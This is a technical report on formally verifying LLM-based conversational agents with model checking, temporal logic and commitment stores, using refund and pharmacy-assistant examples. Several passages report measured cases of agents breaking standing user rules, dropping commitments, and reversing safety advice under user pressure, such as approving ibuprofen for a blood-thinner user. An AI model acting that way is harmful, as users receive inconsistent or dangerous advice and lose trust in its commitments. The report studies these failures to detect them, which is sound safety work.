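# Automated verification of reachable dialogue paths in LLM-based agents

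## What the check decides and how model checking works

Automated verification of reachable dialogue paths checks whether a conversational agent could, in some conversation, contradict itself, drop a commitment or give harmful advice. The agents run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text piece by piece. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM agent as a system in which the LLM serves as a reasoning engine that selects and orders actions, such as calls to other software. For example, a shop's support agent might look up orders and issue refunds. If it promises a refund early in a conversation and refuses the same refund ten turns later, a customer may be the first person to see the problem. The method replaces the agent with a much simpler model of what can happen in a conversation, and a computer then searches that model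 for a bad outcome.

Such failures do occur. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a benchmark built on interactive stories, models often accepted players' claims that contradicted facts the story had already established. In May 2026, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero of Umeå University in Sweden called for tools that explore reachable dialogue paths and identify whether undesirable patterns could arise. They explained why in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (2026), presented at a conference on multi-agent systems. Older agents had explicit beliefs, intentions and rules that a verifier could inspect. An LLM has no such explicit record, so good behaviour over ten turns does not guarantee good behaviour on the eleventh. Their position paper includes a four-move worked example but no experiment.

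The underlying technique, model checking, dates from the early 1980s, when Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France developed it independently. Engineers have since applied it to computer chips, communication protocols and spacecraft software.

### States, moves and paths

Model checking works on a transition system. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) defines a transition system as a set S of states, a relation R that holds between two states when a single move leads from the first to the second, and a labelling L that gives the atomic propositions, or yes-or-no facts, that are true in each state. This report uses "dialogue model" for a transition system that represents a conversation and "dialogue state" for each of its states.

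Take the refund agent, and suppose the model keeps four facts:

- *asked*: the user has asked for a refund
- *late*: the user has given a purchase date outside the refund period
- *promised*: the agent has promised the refund
- *refused*: the agent has refused it

Each combination of the four facts is a dialogue state, so there are sixteen states. Once a fact becomes true, it stays true. The user has two moves, asking for the refund and giving the late date, and can make them in either order. The agent can promise the refund if the user has asked for it and no date has been given, and can refuse it once the user has both asked and given the late date.

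A path is a sequence of states and moves that represents one possible conversation. A state is reachable if some path leads to it from the start. Only eight of the sixteen states are reachable here. For instance, the agent never refuses without a date, which rules out every state with *refused* but not *late*. The forbidden states are those in which *promised* and *refused* both hold. If one of them is reachable, the model checker returns a path to it as a counterexample. Forbidden patterns that depend on the order of events need temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never A after B".

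### Searching for a forbidden state

Breadth-first search is the simplest way to settle the question. It visits states in order of their distance from the start. A tutorial for the specification language TLA+, TLA+'s *Model-Checking Safety Properties*, builds a small model checker around it. The program keeps a queue of states waiting for examination, a visited set of all states found so far, and for every state its parent, meaning the state from which the search first stepped to it. It then proceeds as follows:

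1. Put the start state in the queue and in the visited set, with no parent.
2. Take the state at the front of the queue and test whether it is forbidden.
3. If it is, follow the parents back to the start, reverse the list and report it as the counterexample.
4. If it is not, work out every state one move away. Ignore those already in the visited set. Add the others to the visited set and to the back of the queue, and store the current state as their parent.
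5. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

On the refund agent the search runs like this:

| Round | State at the front of the queue | States added, with this state as parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start (no facts) | asked; late |
| 2 | asked | asked + late; asked + promised |
| 3 | late | none, since asked + late is already in the visited set |
| 4 | asked + late | asked + late + refused |
| 5 | asked + promised | asked + promised + late |
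| 6 | asked + late + refused | none |
| 7 | asked + promised + late | asked + promised + late + refused |
| 8 | asked + promised + late + refused | forbidden, so the search stops |

Following the parents back from round 8 and reversing the list gives a four-move conversation in which the user asks, the agent promises, the user mentions the late date, and the agent refuses. The agent follows its rules throughout, so the fault lies in the rules, which let it promise before it has seen a date.

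Suppose the shop changes the rule so that the agent can promise a refund only after seeing a date inside the refund period. The only date in this model is a late one, so the agent can never make the promise, and five reachable states remain. The search empties the queue without finding a forbidden state, so the result is clean.

Breadth-first search also finds the shortest counterexample, which matters when a person has to read it. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes the same search in TLC, a checker that engineers used on a multiprocessor design. TLC guarantees the shortest path only when it searches with a single worker thread. To save space, it stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each visited state instead of the state itself.

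The search is guaranteed to end only if the number of reachable states is finite. A transcript can always grow by another turn, so a model that treated every transcript as a separate state would have infinitely many states. Yu and colleagues had the same problem with message queues of unlimited length, and their example caps each queue at three messages. A dialogue could be limited in the same way by capping the number of turns, but a check that found no errors would then cover only conversations within the cap.

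Finite models can still be too big to check. Every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so thirty facts allow more than a billion. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) puts the limit at roughly 10^8 to 10^9 states for checkers that list states one at a time, though compact representations had handled 10^20 and far more on specific problems. Much of the skill in model checking therefore lies in abstraction, which treats conversations as one state if they agree on the few facts the model keeps.

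### When replies have probabilities

The refund model shows what can happen but not how often. This omission matters for an LLM because it draws each piece of text at random from a probability distribution, and very few replies have a probability of exactly zero. Almost any reply may therefore be possible, so it is often more useful to ask how likely a reply is.

A Markov chain adds probabilities for moving to each possible next state, which depend only on the current state. In an invented example, after the user's request, the conversation moves to a promise with probability 0.2 and to a late date with probability 0.8. After a promise, the user mentions the late date with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves. If the user mentions it, the agent refuses with probability 0.9. Only one path leads from the request to the contradiction, so the probability of the contradiction is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9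 = 0.09.

The 0.5 is the least reliable figure because it is a guess about how users behave. A Markov decision process lets the modeller leave such choices open. In some states several actions are available, each with its own probabilities, and the model does not fix which one occurs. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, note that these open choices can represent an adversarial environment, and that the checker then has to establish the property for every way of making them. If the refund model leaves open whether the user mentions the date, the probability of contradiction ranges from 0, for a user who never does, to 0.2 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.18, for one who always does. A shop that wants an assurance that holds for all users has to use the upper figure, 0.18.

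This worst case can be too pessimistic. Hensel and colleagues give the example of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where an opponent who can see the secret code wins trivially. Similarly, it is unrealistic to assume a user who can see the agent's hidden records and picks every message accordingly. The user model is the assumption about what the user may say, expressed as either a set of moves or a probability distribution, and any probability the checker reports depends on it.

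### Testing, monitoring and model checking

Most evaluations of LLM agents are tests that run some conversations and examine the replies. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a typical example, places a constraint in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and uses a second LLM, GPT-5.4, to label each reply as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. It also asks the model under test to list the constraints it has received. Testing has the advantage of exercising the real agent on real text, but it covers only the conversations that someone ran. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* used an adversarial player to provoke failures, and it acknowledges that this player represents one strategy and that real users may expose other weaknesses.

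Runtime monitoring checks the conversation in progress. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) define a monitor as a device that reads a finite record of a run and gives a verdict. They argue for adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", to true and false. Under the rule "never contradict an earlier promise", the monitor reports false as soon as a contradiction appears. Until then it should report "inconclusive", since the next turn could still break the rule. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) applies monitoring to LLM conversations. An LLM translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations, and a conventional program uses them to update a map of what each claim rests on and whether it still stands. The system can then check at each turn whether the next reply traces back to earlier commitments. A monitor needs no model of the agent and can catch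 a bad reply before the user sees it. However, it cannot check conversations that have not happened, and in *Grounded Continuation* a misreading by the LLM would put wrong facts into the map.

Model checking covers every path of a model, including those that no tester thought of and no user has yet taken. Baier and Katoen report that it exposed five unknown errors in one module of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft's control software. Testing missed a bug identical to one that model checking had found elsewhere, and that bug halted part of the software during a flight experiment 96 million kilometres from Earth.

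### What comes back from the checker

A check can find a violating path, establish that the model contains none, or compute a probability. It can also run out of time or memory before producing a usable result.

When the checker finds a violating path, someone has to diagnose the cause before repairing the agent. Baier and Katoen list three possible causes: the model may describe the system incorrectly, the design may have a real fault, or the formal property may not express what its author meant. When the checker finds no violating path, the result covers only the properties someone wrote down. The refund model contains no facts about medicines, so a clean result on it provides no evidence about the agent's medical advice.

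The checker can compute the probability of reaching a bad state, or it can decide whether that probability stays below a threshold such as 0.1.

Checks of large models often run out of resources, and this does not count as a weak pass. Dantas and colleagues surveyed work on LLM agents that plan and use tools, excluding pure chatbot safety, and found that existing verified systems handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions. Checking a small model can still reveal errors. For one specification of computer memory, TLC could exhaustively check only a model with two processors making at most one request each, yet Yu and colleagues found an error in the specification this way.

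### From the model back to the agent

All of these results are about the model, and Baier and Katoen warn that any such verification is "only as good as the model of the system". Building a good model is the hardest part of the method for an LLM agent.

Clarke and colleagues give the exact condition under which a clean result for a simplified model carries over to the larger system. The start of the system must correspond to the start of the model, every step the system can take must have a matching step in the model, and the two must agree on the facts that the model keeps. Any property of the form "on every path, X holds" that is true of the model is then also true of the system.

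For hardware, engineers can generate the model from the circuit description, so its steps match the circuit's with little extra work. An LLM's weights contain no list of dialogue moves, so somebody has to write the moves down or infer them from conversations, and may miss some. For example, the repaired refund model passed its check, but it has no move for a user who gives a recent purchase date, obtains the promise and then corrects the date. A deployed agent with the repaired rule could promise a refund and then refuse it in that conversation, even though the check's result is correct for the model.

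The opposite error is to include moves that the agent cannot make. The checker may then return a spurious counterexample, a path that exists in the model but not in the system. Clarke and colleagues handle these by trying each counterexample on the real system and refining the model whenever the system cannot reproduce it. An LLM agent can reply differently to the same user messages, so one attempt that doesn't produce the violation is only weak evidence that the counterexample is spurious. The tester has to replay the user's side of the path many times.

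## Representing a conversation as a set of states

The refund model was easy to search because it keeps only four facts. For a real agent, someone has to decide which facts to keep, and that choice determines whether a search can finish and which faults it can find.

### Why transcripts make poor states

The most faithful option is to treat each full transcript as a state. If a modeller sorts user messages into 10 kinds and agent replies into 5, a turn (one message and one reply) can go 10 × 5 = 50 ways, and six turns give 50^6 = 15,625,000,000 transcripts. That exceeds the 10^8 to 10^9 states that Baier and Katoen give as the limit for checkers that list states one at a time, and each further turn multiplies the count by 50. Real messages vary far more than ten kinds allow, so the true number is larger.

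Transcripts also make the visited set useless. Two different conversations never produce the same transcript, so the search would have to follow every branch separately.

If the model records 12 yes-or-no facts instead, it has at most 2^12 = 4,096 states, however long the conversation is. Each state represents about 3.8 million of the six-turn histories on average, or more if some combinations of facts never occur.

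*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses this kind of merging to train LLMs to ask clarifying questions. Its graph of a conversation has one node for each set of facts the agent has collected, so conversations in which the agent collected the same facts in a different order share a node. Five facts can be collected in 120 orders but form only 32 sets. Because several conversation histories can lead to the same node, the method prompts the LLM with the one that reached it by the shortest path. Dropping the other histories is harmless only if the LLM would have continued in much the same way from each of them.

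### What the kept facts leave out

That condition has an exact form. Write h for a history and α(h) for the state that represents it. Merging loses nothing if, for any two histories h and h′ with α(h) = α(h′),

P(next move | h) = P(next move | h′) for every next move.

LLMs rarely meet this condition exactly, and the effect depends on the type of state model. If the model only lists which moves are possible, the modeller can give each state every move that any of its histories allows. This keeps all the real paths but may add spurious ones. There is no equally simple fix for a model with probabilities, because a single probability for a merged state averages over its histories and will be too low for some conversations and too high for others.

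In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a special case of the condition, in which a model must give the same final answer whether the user supplies the information in one message or over several turns. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 90.2% of mathematics problems when they were given in one message and 65.9% when they were given over several turns. The researchers suggest that the model guesses before it has all the information and then relies on those guesses in its final answer. Training the model to match its own one-message behaviour raised its multi-turn accuracy to 82.5% and left its one-message accuracy unchanged. A state that holds only the facts the user supplied therefore describes some models better than others, and training can improve the fit.

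Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using five models and six kinds of task. Spreading the information over several turns lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 0.224 (Qwen3-14B). They then took 157 failed conversations on pass-or-fail tasks that the model had solved from a single message. They replayed these conversations, each time keeping the user's messages unchanged and replacing one earlier reply with a neutral acknowledgement. In 76 of the 157, at least one such replacement turned the failure into a success.

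Some of those reversals are probably due to chance. When Li and colleagues ran 60 of the most influential replacements two more times, only 43 had the same type of effect in all three runs. But in a control on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, editing gave an average gain of 0.085 over replaying the conversation without an edit. The agent's own earlier replies affect what it does next, so a modeller may need to keep facts about them in the state, such as whether the agent has already offered a tentative answer.

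Another common simplification is to keep only current values. A traditional booking system overwrites "Tuesday" when the user changes the day to Wednesday. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) found that eight LLMs did not overwrite old values this cleanly. They blocked each model's access to the place where the user had stated a value and measured how its preferences changed. Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four of the eight depended more on the old one. A user who first denies taking other medicines and then mentions a blood thinner may therefore get different advice from a user who mentions it at the start. A representation that keeps only the current list of medicines puts both users in the same state.

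Keeping every fact that might matter would make the model too big to check. A reasonable approach is to start with the facts that appear in the forbidden patterns and add others when conversations in the same state continue differently.

### Commitment stores

If the forbidden patterns concern contradictions and broken promises, the most important facts are the agent's own statements. Argumentation theory's standard record of these is the commitment store, which Charles Hamblin brought into the study of dialogue in 1970. *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, develops the idea, treating a dialogue as a game in which moves change what each speaker is committed to. Most commitments come from what a speaker has openly said, which suits LLMs because nobody has to work out what the model believes.

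Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, summarises and extends the book's account. A speaker who asserts something has to defend it if challenged. A speaker who merely concedes something lets the other side use it in arguments but need not defend it. Three kinds of move change the store:

- Asserting a statement adds it as an assertion and also as a concession, since every assertion is a concession too.
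- Conceding a statement adds it as a concession only.
- Withdrawing a statement removes it and may force the speaker to remove others.

Suppose an assistant tells a user that ibuprofen is safe because the dose is low and low doses do not cause bleeding. The user questions the claim about low doses, and the assistant withdraws it. Krabbe's rule then removes the rest of the argument, so the assistant no longer offers the low dose as a reason. The rule also removes any reasons the assistant gave for the withdrawn claim, any reasons it gave for those, and so on. The conclusion that ibuprofen is safe stays in the store until the assistant withdraws it separately. It may well be useful for a verifier to detect when advice remains in the store after the reasons for it have been removed.

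Krabbe does not treat withdrawing a statement as a fault in itself, since a person who never did so, even under cogent arguments, would hardly count as a reasonable discussant. Speakers may withdraw some concessions, which Krabbe calls presumptions, only if they can justify doing so. A model that flagged every withdrawal would penalise an assistant for correcting its mistakes. The state needs a further fact, such as whether the user has supplied new information since the original statement, to separate corrections from unexplained reversals.

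A list of current commitments is also too little to predict what a withdrawal will do. In the logic that Yamada (2012), in *Dynamic Logic of Propositional Commitments*, builds on Walton and Krabbe's work, speakers are committed to everything that follows from their statements. After a withdrawal, they have the commitments they would have had without ever making the withdrawn statement. Consider two assistants:

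- Assistant A says "you take a blood thinner", "people on blood thinners should avoid ibuprofen" and "you should avoid ibuprofen".
- Assistant B says only the first two.

Both assistants have the same commitments, because the third statement follows from the others. The user then explains that the blood thinner was a misunderstanding, and both assistants withdraw the first statement. Assistant A is still committed to "you should avoid ibuprofen" because it said so outright, but Assistant B is not. The state therefore has to record which statements the speaker has made and not withdrawn. A program can work out the commitments from those.

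The number of possible stores grows quickly with the number of statements tracked. If a model records, for each of ten statements, whether one speaker has asserted it and whether they have conceded it, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible stores.

The runtime monitor in *Grounded Continuation* maintains a map of claims that serves as a modern commitment store for LLM conversations. Experiments with it support Krabbe's point that withdrawing one claim can affect others. In 64 test scenarios with the correct links supplied, following the links from a withdrawn premise for one step identified exactly the right set of affected claims in only 13 scenarios, while following them to the end did so in all 64. The map has no fixed size because each new claim adds a record, and reasserting an abandoned claim adds another. This is fine for monitoring one conversation, but a search through all possible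 conversations would need a cap on the number of claims.

### The Umeå proposal

Nieves and colleagues also start from the theory of formal dialogue. Their procedure uses a verification agent, which can gather evidence in two ways. In direct verification it questions the LLM agent itself. In observational verification it reads a conversation between the LLM agent and a human without intervening. Either way it obtains an ordered list of moves, each with a speaker, an act and a content. The acts are:

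- *open*, which introduces a topic
- *assert*, which puts forward an argument ⟨S, c⟩, where S is a set of supporting statements and c is the conclusion
- *close*, which takes no content and ends a speaker's contribution

A well-formed dialogue begins with *open*, continues with assertions related to the topic, and ends with a *close* from each participant, with the initiator closing last.

The next step translates the dialogue into logic. Each assertion ⟨S, c⟩ becomes a rule S ⇒ c, "from S, infer c", and together the rules form the dialogue theory Σ_D. The verifier combines it with two other sets of formulas: Σ_P, which describes the protocol, and Σ_V, which describes the properties that the agent's behaviour should have. The dialogue passes if

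Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥,

meaning that no contradiction follows from the three sets together. Nieves and colleagues leave open which logic to use. If a contradiction does follow, the agent may have broken the protocol, made incompatible assertions or violated a required property. The required properties may also be badly written or too strict.

In the paper's example, the verification agent opens topic T. The LLM agent asserts q on the basis of p, then r on the basis of q, and the verification agent closes. The dialogue theory is therefore {p ⇒ q, q ⇒ r}. If Σ_V requires that r not follow from p, the two rules together contradict it and the check fails. Suppose p is "the user takes a blood thinner and has a headache", q is "the user needs a painkiller" and r is "the user should take ibuprofen". Neither assertion leads from p to r by itself, so a reviewer who judged the replies one at a time could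 miss the problem.

The proposal has no move for withdrawing an assertion. If an assistant recommends ibuprofen, learns that the user takes a blood thinner and corrects itself, both recommendations stay in Σ_D, and the dialogue may fail the test because of the correction. Because Σ_D is a set of rules, it also doesn't record which recommendation came first. A commitment store would handle the withdrawal, and an extra fact could record the order.

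A larger gap is that the test applies to one recorded dialogue. Nieves and colleagues leave exploring reachable paths and extracting commitments from LLM text to future work. Their formalism could support such an exploration by using the dialogue theory after each move as the state, so that each new assertion would lead to a state with one more rule. With a fixed list of k possible rules, there are at most 2^k theories, and a search could run the consistency test on each one it reached. Someone would still have to write the list and determine which assertions the agent might make in each state.

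### Agents that keep an explicit state

Some agents already keep part of their state outside the LLM, which gives the modeller a starting point. *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, Genie, designed to avoid dialogue trees. In a dialogue tree, developers write out every path by hand, and the number of paths grows exponentially. A Genie developer instead fills in a worksheet that lists the information the agent needs, the conditions under which it needs each item and the actions that follow.

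At each turn in Genie, an LLM translates the user's message into updates to the worksheet. A conventional program applies them and selects the agent's next act, such as asking for a missing item or requesting confirmation. An LLM then puts the act into words. In a study with 62 participants and three practical tasks, users reached their goal in 82.8% of cases with Genie and in 21.8% with GPT-4 Turbo calling the same kinds of tools directly. That comparison is too old to be good evidence about current models. The design is still useful for verification because a program chooses the acts, so a checker can work from the program's rules. The modeller would have to simplify the state first, since worksheet fields can hold a practically unlimited range of names, dates and other values. Recording only whether each field is empty, filled or confirmed would make the number of states finite.

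In *FASTRIC* (2025), the designer writes a prompt that lists the states, the triggers that lead from one to another, and the final states, and the LLM is meant to follow it. In the paper's tutoring example, a student chooses easy or hard questions and enters the corresponding loop of question, answer and evaluation. A checker could search these states very quickly, but the result would describe the designer's instructions, which the LLM may not follow.

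Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how far an agent's behaviour departs from such a state. Their agent managed projects of 15 steps, each of which was to do, blocked, done or cancelled. Users requested steps out of order, cancelled some and referred back to finished ones. With Qwen3-235B, and without a reasoning phase before each turn, the share of projects completed without error depended on how the state reached the agent:

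| How the state reached the agent | Projects without error |
|---|---|
| Only through the transcript | 38% |
| As an accurate checklist, shown every turn | 55% |
| As an instruction each turn, saying what the state implied | 84% |
| As an instruction, with a program blocking forbidden actions | 98% |

In one conversation the agent acknowledged that the checklist marked a step as done, and then did the step again. Finding no errors in a state diagram is therefore weak evidence that an agent free to ignore the diagram will behave correctly. Letting the model reason before each turn narrowed the differences considerably. A program can block a forbidden action but cannot make the agent carry out a required one. On another benchmark, where the agent had to recognise cues in ordinary text, a smaller model did worse when a program enforced the model's judgement of those cues than when the model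 had only the transcript.

Their state also illustrates a way to save space, which is to leave out facts that follow from other facts. Fifteen steps with four possible statuses each give 4^15, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. But a program can work out whether an unfinished step is blocked from the steps it depends on. For a fixed plan, it only has to store whether each step is unfinished, done or cancelled, which gives 3^15, or about 14.3 million, combinations.

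### The pharmacy example

The rest of this report uses one example with invented figures. A user who takes a blood thinner asks a pharmacy assistant about ibuprofen, which can increase the risk of bleeding for such users. The assistant should advise against it and should not change its advice under pressure. Four facts are enough to describe the conversation: whether the assistant knows about the blood thinner, whether it has advised against ibuprofen, whether it has approved ibuprofen, and whether the conversation has ended. Of the sixteen combinations, the model uses six:

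| State | Situation | Final? |
|---|---|---|
| S | Start; the user has not yet mentioned the blood thinner | No |
| K | Blood thinner known; the assistant has given no clear advice | No |
| N | The assistant has advised against ibuprofen | No |
| Y1 | The assistant has approved ibuprofen without advising against it earlier | Yes |
| Y2 | The assistant has approved ibuprofen after advising against it | Yes |
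| E | The conversation has ended with the advice against ibuprofen standing | Yes |

The conversation moves from S to K when the user mentions the blood thinner. The assistant's first clear advice then leads to N or Y1. In N, the user may ask again. The conversation stays in N if the assistant repeats its advice and moves to Y2 if the assistant gives in. If the user instead accepts the advice and leaves, the conversation moves to E. The model stops following a conversation once it reaches a final state.

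Y1 and Y2 both contain harmful advice, but only Y2 contains a contradiction. A model with a single state for "approved" could not represent this difference, which the formulas in the next section rely on.

The six states still leave out a lot. Because Y1 is final, the model can't distinguish an assistant that approves ibuprofen and corrects itself one turn later from one that never corrects itself. It also can't record a user's explanation, after the first advice, that a doctor stopped the blood thinner months ago. Approving ibuprofen might then be right, but the model would still count it as Y2.

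N covers both firm and hesitant advice, and both the user's first request and the fifth. If the assistant is more likely to give in after repeated requests, a model with a single N cannot represent that. The modeler could split N into three states, for one request, two requests, and three or more, which would add two states to the model. Measuring how often the real agent gives in after each request would show whether the split is necessary.

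## Writing contradiction, unstable commitment and harmful advice as formulas

A model checker needs an exact description of what to look for. "The assistant must not contradict itself" is too vague, because it is unclear whether an assistant that corrects a mistake has broken the rule. Nieves and colleagues list incompatible and unstable commitments among the problems that verification should catch, but they don't write a formula for either. Such rules can be written exactly in temporal logic, and a program can turn each formula into a search for a reachable state.

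### Linear temporal logic

The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for reasoning about programs in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false at a given step of a path. It combines atomic propositions using ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("implies"), together with operators about time:

| Operator | True at a step if | Example, read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ holds at the next step | X approved: "at the next step, the assistant has approved ibuprofen" |
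| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds now or at some later step | F approved: "sooner or later, the assistant has approved ibuprofen" |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬approved: "the assistant never approves ibuprofen" |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | ¬approved U asked: "the assistant does not approve ibuprofen until it has asked about other medicines" |

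The only basic temporal operators are "next" and "until" (U). *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines "eventually φ" (F φ) as "true U φ" and "always φ" (G φ) as ¬F¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when its negation never does.

"Until" is useful for rules about order. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses it for the rule that an agent may issue a refund only after a policy check:

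(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

This reads "there is no refund until there is a policy check, or there is never a refund". The second half is necessary because U requires the check to happen at some point. Without this half, a conversation with neither a check nor a refund would break the rule. Checking and refunding are both legitimate actions, so a filter applied to one action at a time cannot detect a violation.

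Standard LTL describes infinite paths, but conversations end. LTL on finite traces (LTLf) has the same syntax, as *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) explains, but some formulas change meaning. X φ is always false at the last step because there is no next step. G F φ means "φ keeps recurring forever" on an infinite path, but only "φ holds at the last step" on a finite one.

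The difference matters most for rules that require something to happen. For example, G(question → F answer) means that every question eventually gets an answer. During a conversation, an answer may still come, so a monitor has to report "inconclusive". Under LTLf, any question left unanswered when the conversation ends is a violation. Contradictions, unstable commitments and harmful advice are simpler to check because each is a bad event that is visible as soon as it happens.

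### Defining the patterns

The formulas for the pharmacy assistant use six facts:

- *danger*: the user has mentioned the blood thinner and has not since said that they stopped taking it
- *checked*: the assistant has asked about other medicines, or the user has mentioned them
- *against*: the assistant has advised against ibuprofen
- *approved*: the assistant has approved ibuprofen
- *withdrawn*: the assistant has taken back its advice against ibuprofen
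- *new*: since that advice, the user has given information that bears on it

A contradiction is a pair of incompatible assertions that both stand, meaning that the assistant has made both and withdrawn neither:

F(against ∧ approved ∧ ¬withdrawn)

In words, the formula is "At some point, the assistant has both advised against ibuprofen and approved it, and has not taken back the advice against it." It does not need a fact for whether the assistant withdrew its approval, because the model covers a conversation only until the assistant approves ibuprofen.

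An unstable commitment is a reversal without new information:

F(against ∧ approved ∧ ¬new)

"Sooner or later, the assistant has approved ibuprofen after advising against it, although the user has told it nothing new that matters."

Harmful advice is approval given despite a known danger, or before anyone has checked for one:

F(approved ∧ (danger ∨ ¬checked))

"Sooner or later, the assistant has approved ibuprofen while it knows of a danger or has not checked for one."

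All three formulas describe what should not happen, so the rule for the agent is the negation of each. For example, ¬F(against ∧ approved ∧ ¬withdrawn) is equivalent to G ¬(against ∧ approved ∧ ¬withdrawn), meaning that there is never a contradiction.

*Withdrawn* and *new* separate contradictions from unstable commitments. Suppose the assistant has advised against ibuprofen and now approves it:

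| What the user has done since the advice | What the assistant does with its earlier advice | Contradiction? | Unstable commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only insisted | Ignores it | Yes | Yes |
| Only insisted | Takes it back | No | Yes |
| Said that a doctor stopped the blood thinner | Ignores it | Yes | No |
| Said that a doctor stopped the blood thinner | Takes it back | No | No |

The third row is debatable because most listeners would take the approval as replacing the earlier warning, even though the assistant never says so. A modeller who agrees can treat *withdrawn* as true whenever an approval follows relevant new information. Every contradiction in this model is then also an unstable commitment, but an assistant that openly changes its mind under pressure still shows unstable commitment without contradiction.

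The six-state model has a single Y2 for all four rows. If the assistant takes back its advice only in the reply that approves ibuprofen, the model needs two versions of N (with and without new information) and four of Y2, which makes ten states.

The definition of an unstable commitment should also depend on the direction of the change. An assistant that approves ibuprofen and then corrects the mistake reverses itself without new information, but few people would want to forbid that correction. The formula above covers only the change from warning to approval.

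*New* may be the hardest of the six facts to label. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) provides the nearest measurements. It distinguishes users who openly revise an earlier request from users who make a conflicting request without acknowledging the conflict, such as someone who plans a family trip with children and later asks for a wine-pairing dinner. When 16 models simply replied to such messages, they recognised an average of 19.79% of the unannounced conflicts. When asked to classify the messages, they found 25% on average, and the best model found 53.33%. A labeller with the same weakness would miss a user's indirect hint that the blood thinner is no longer relevant, and the formula would then flag a justified change of advice. Specialised training may help, since a small model that Wang and colleagues trained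 for the task outperformed much larger general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

### Measured losses of commitment

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* measured a close relative of the unstable commitment, in which a model breaks a standing rule that nobody has changed. A rule in this benchmark binds the model until the user updates or revokes it, so it has the same form as the refund rule:

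(obeyed U revoked) ∨ G obeyed

In one conversation, GPT-5.4 had a rule against recommending products that cost more than $50. Eight turns later it recommended headphones costing $349.

The researchers tested seven models 3 to 12 turns into a conversation, with 125 tests per model. A reply passed only if it completed the user's current task and obeyed the rule. Pass rates ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and the other five models scored between 90.4% and 98.4%.

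For each of the 79 failures, the researchers also asked the model to state the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, and it could do so in 70 cases (88.6%). Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures, but the rule was still stated correctly in 27 of the other 32. Asking an agent whether it remembers its commitments is therefore a poor way to find out whether it keeps them, so the labeller has to judge the agent's actual replies.

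The average pass rate barely changed between turns 3 and 12 but fell more in longer conversations. In a smaller test of three models, the pass rate at turn 12 and turn 50 fell from 100% to 95% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, from 96% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 54% to 32.5% for Gemini. Another follow-up, on exact rules about numbers, format and logic, found a smaller and less regular drop. The six models other than Gemini complied 94.4% of the time at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. At turn 50 they could state every numerical rule but obeyed only 79.2% of them. All five numerical failures involved counting something in the reply, so they may reflect poor counting more than a dropped commitment.

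The benchmark also shows why a state needs the value *withdrawn*. In 35 tests, the user had changed or cancelled the rule. Given only the conversation, the models followed the old rule in one test. Given a reminder that still contained the old rule, they followed it in 26. Given an updated reminder, they never did. An out-of-date record of commitments can therefore cause false alarms in the checker and, if the agent uses the same record, errors in the agent too.

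### From a formula to an automaton

The formulas for the pharmacy assistant are easy to check because the states already record the relevant history. Often they do not, and the order of events matters. Suppose the model only records what happens in each turn: whether the assistant *warns* against ibuprofen, whether it *approves* it, and whether the user *informs* it of something new and relevant before the reply. An unstable commitment is then:

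F(warns ∧ X(¬informs U (approves ∧ ¬informs)))

"The assistant warns against ibuprofen at some turn and approves it at a later turn, and the user gives no new information from the turn after the warning through the turn of the approval."

A program can translate any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton. This is a small machine with a finite number of states and a rule that fixes its next state from its current state and the propositions that are true in the current turn. The automaton for this formula has three states. *Clear* is the starting state, in which no warning is in force. *Warned* means that a warning is in force and the user has given no new information since. *Violated* means that the forbidden pattern has occurred. Assuming that no reply both warns and approves, the automaton works like this:

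| Current state | What happens in the turn | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The assistant warns | Warned |
| Clear | Anything else | Clear |
| Warned | The assistant approves, with no new information | Violated |
| Warned | The user gives new information, and the assistant does not warn again | Clear |
| Warned | Anything else | Warned |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

If the assistant warns, repeats its warning and then gives in, the automaton goes from *clear* to *warned*, stays there for a turn and ends in *violated*. If the user reports after the first warning that a doctor stopped the blood thinner, the automaton returns to *clear* and stays there if the assistant later gives its approval.

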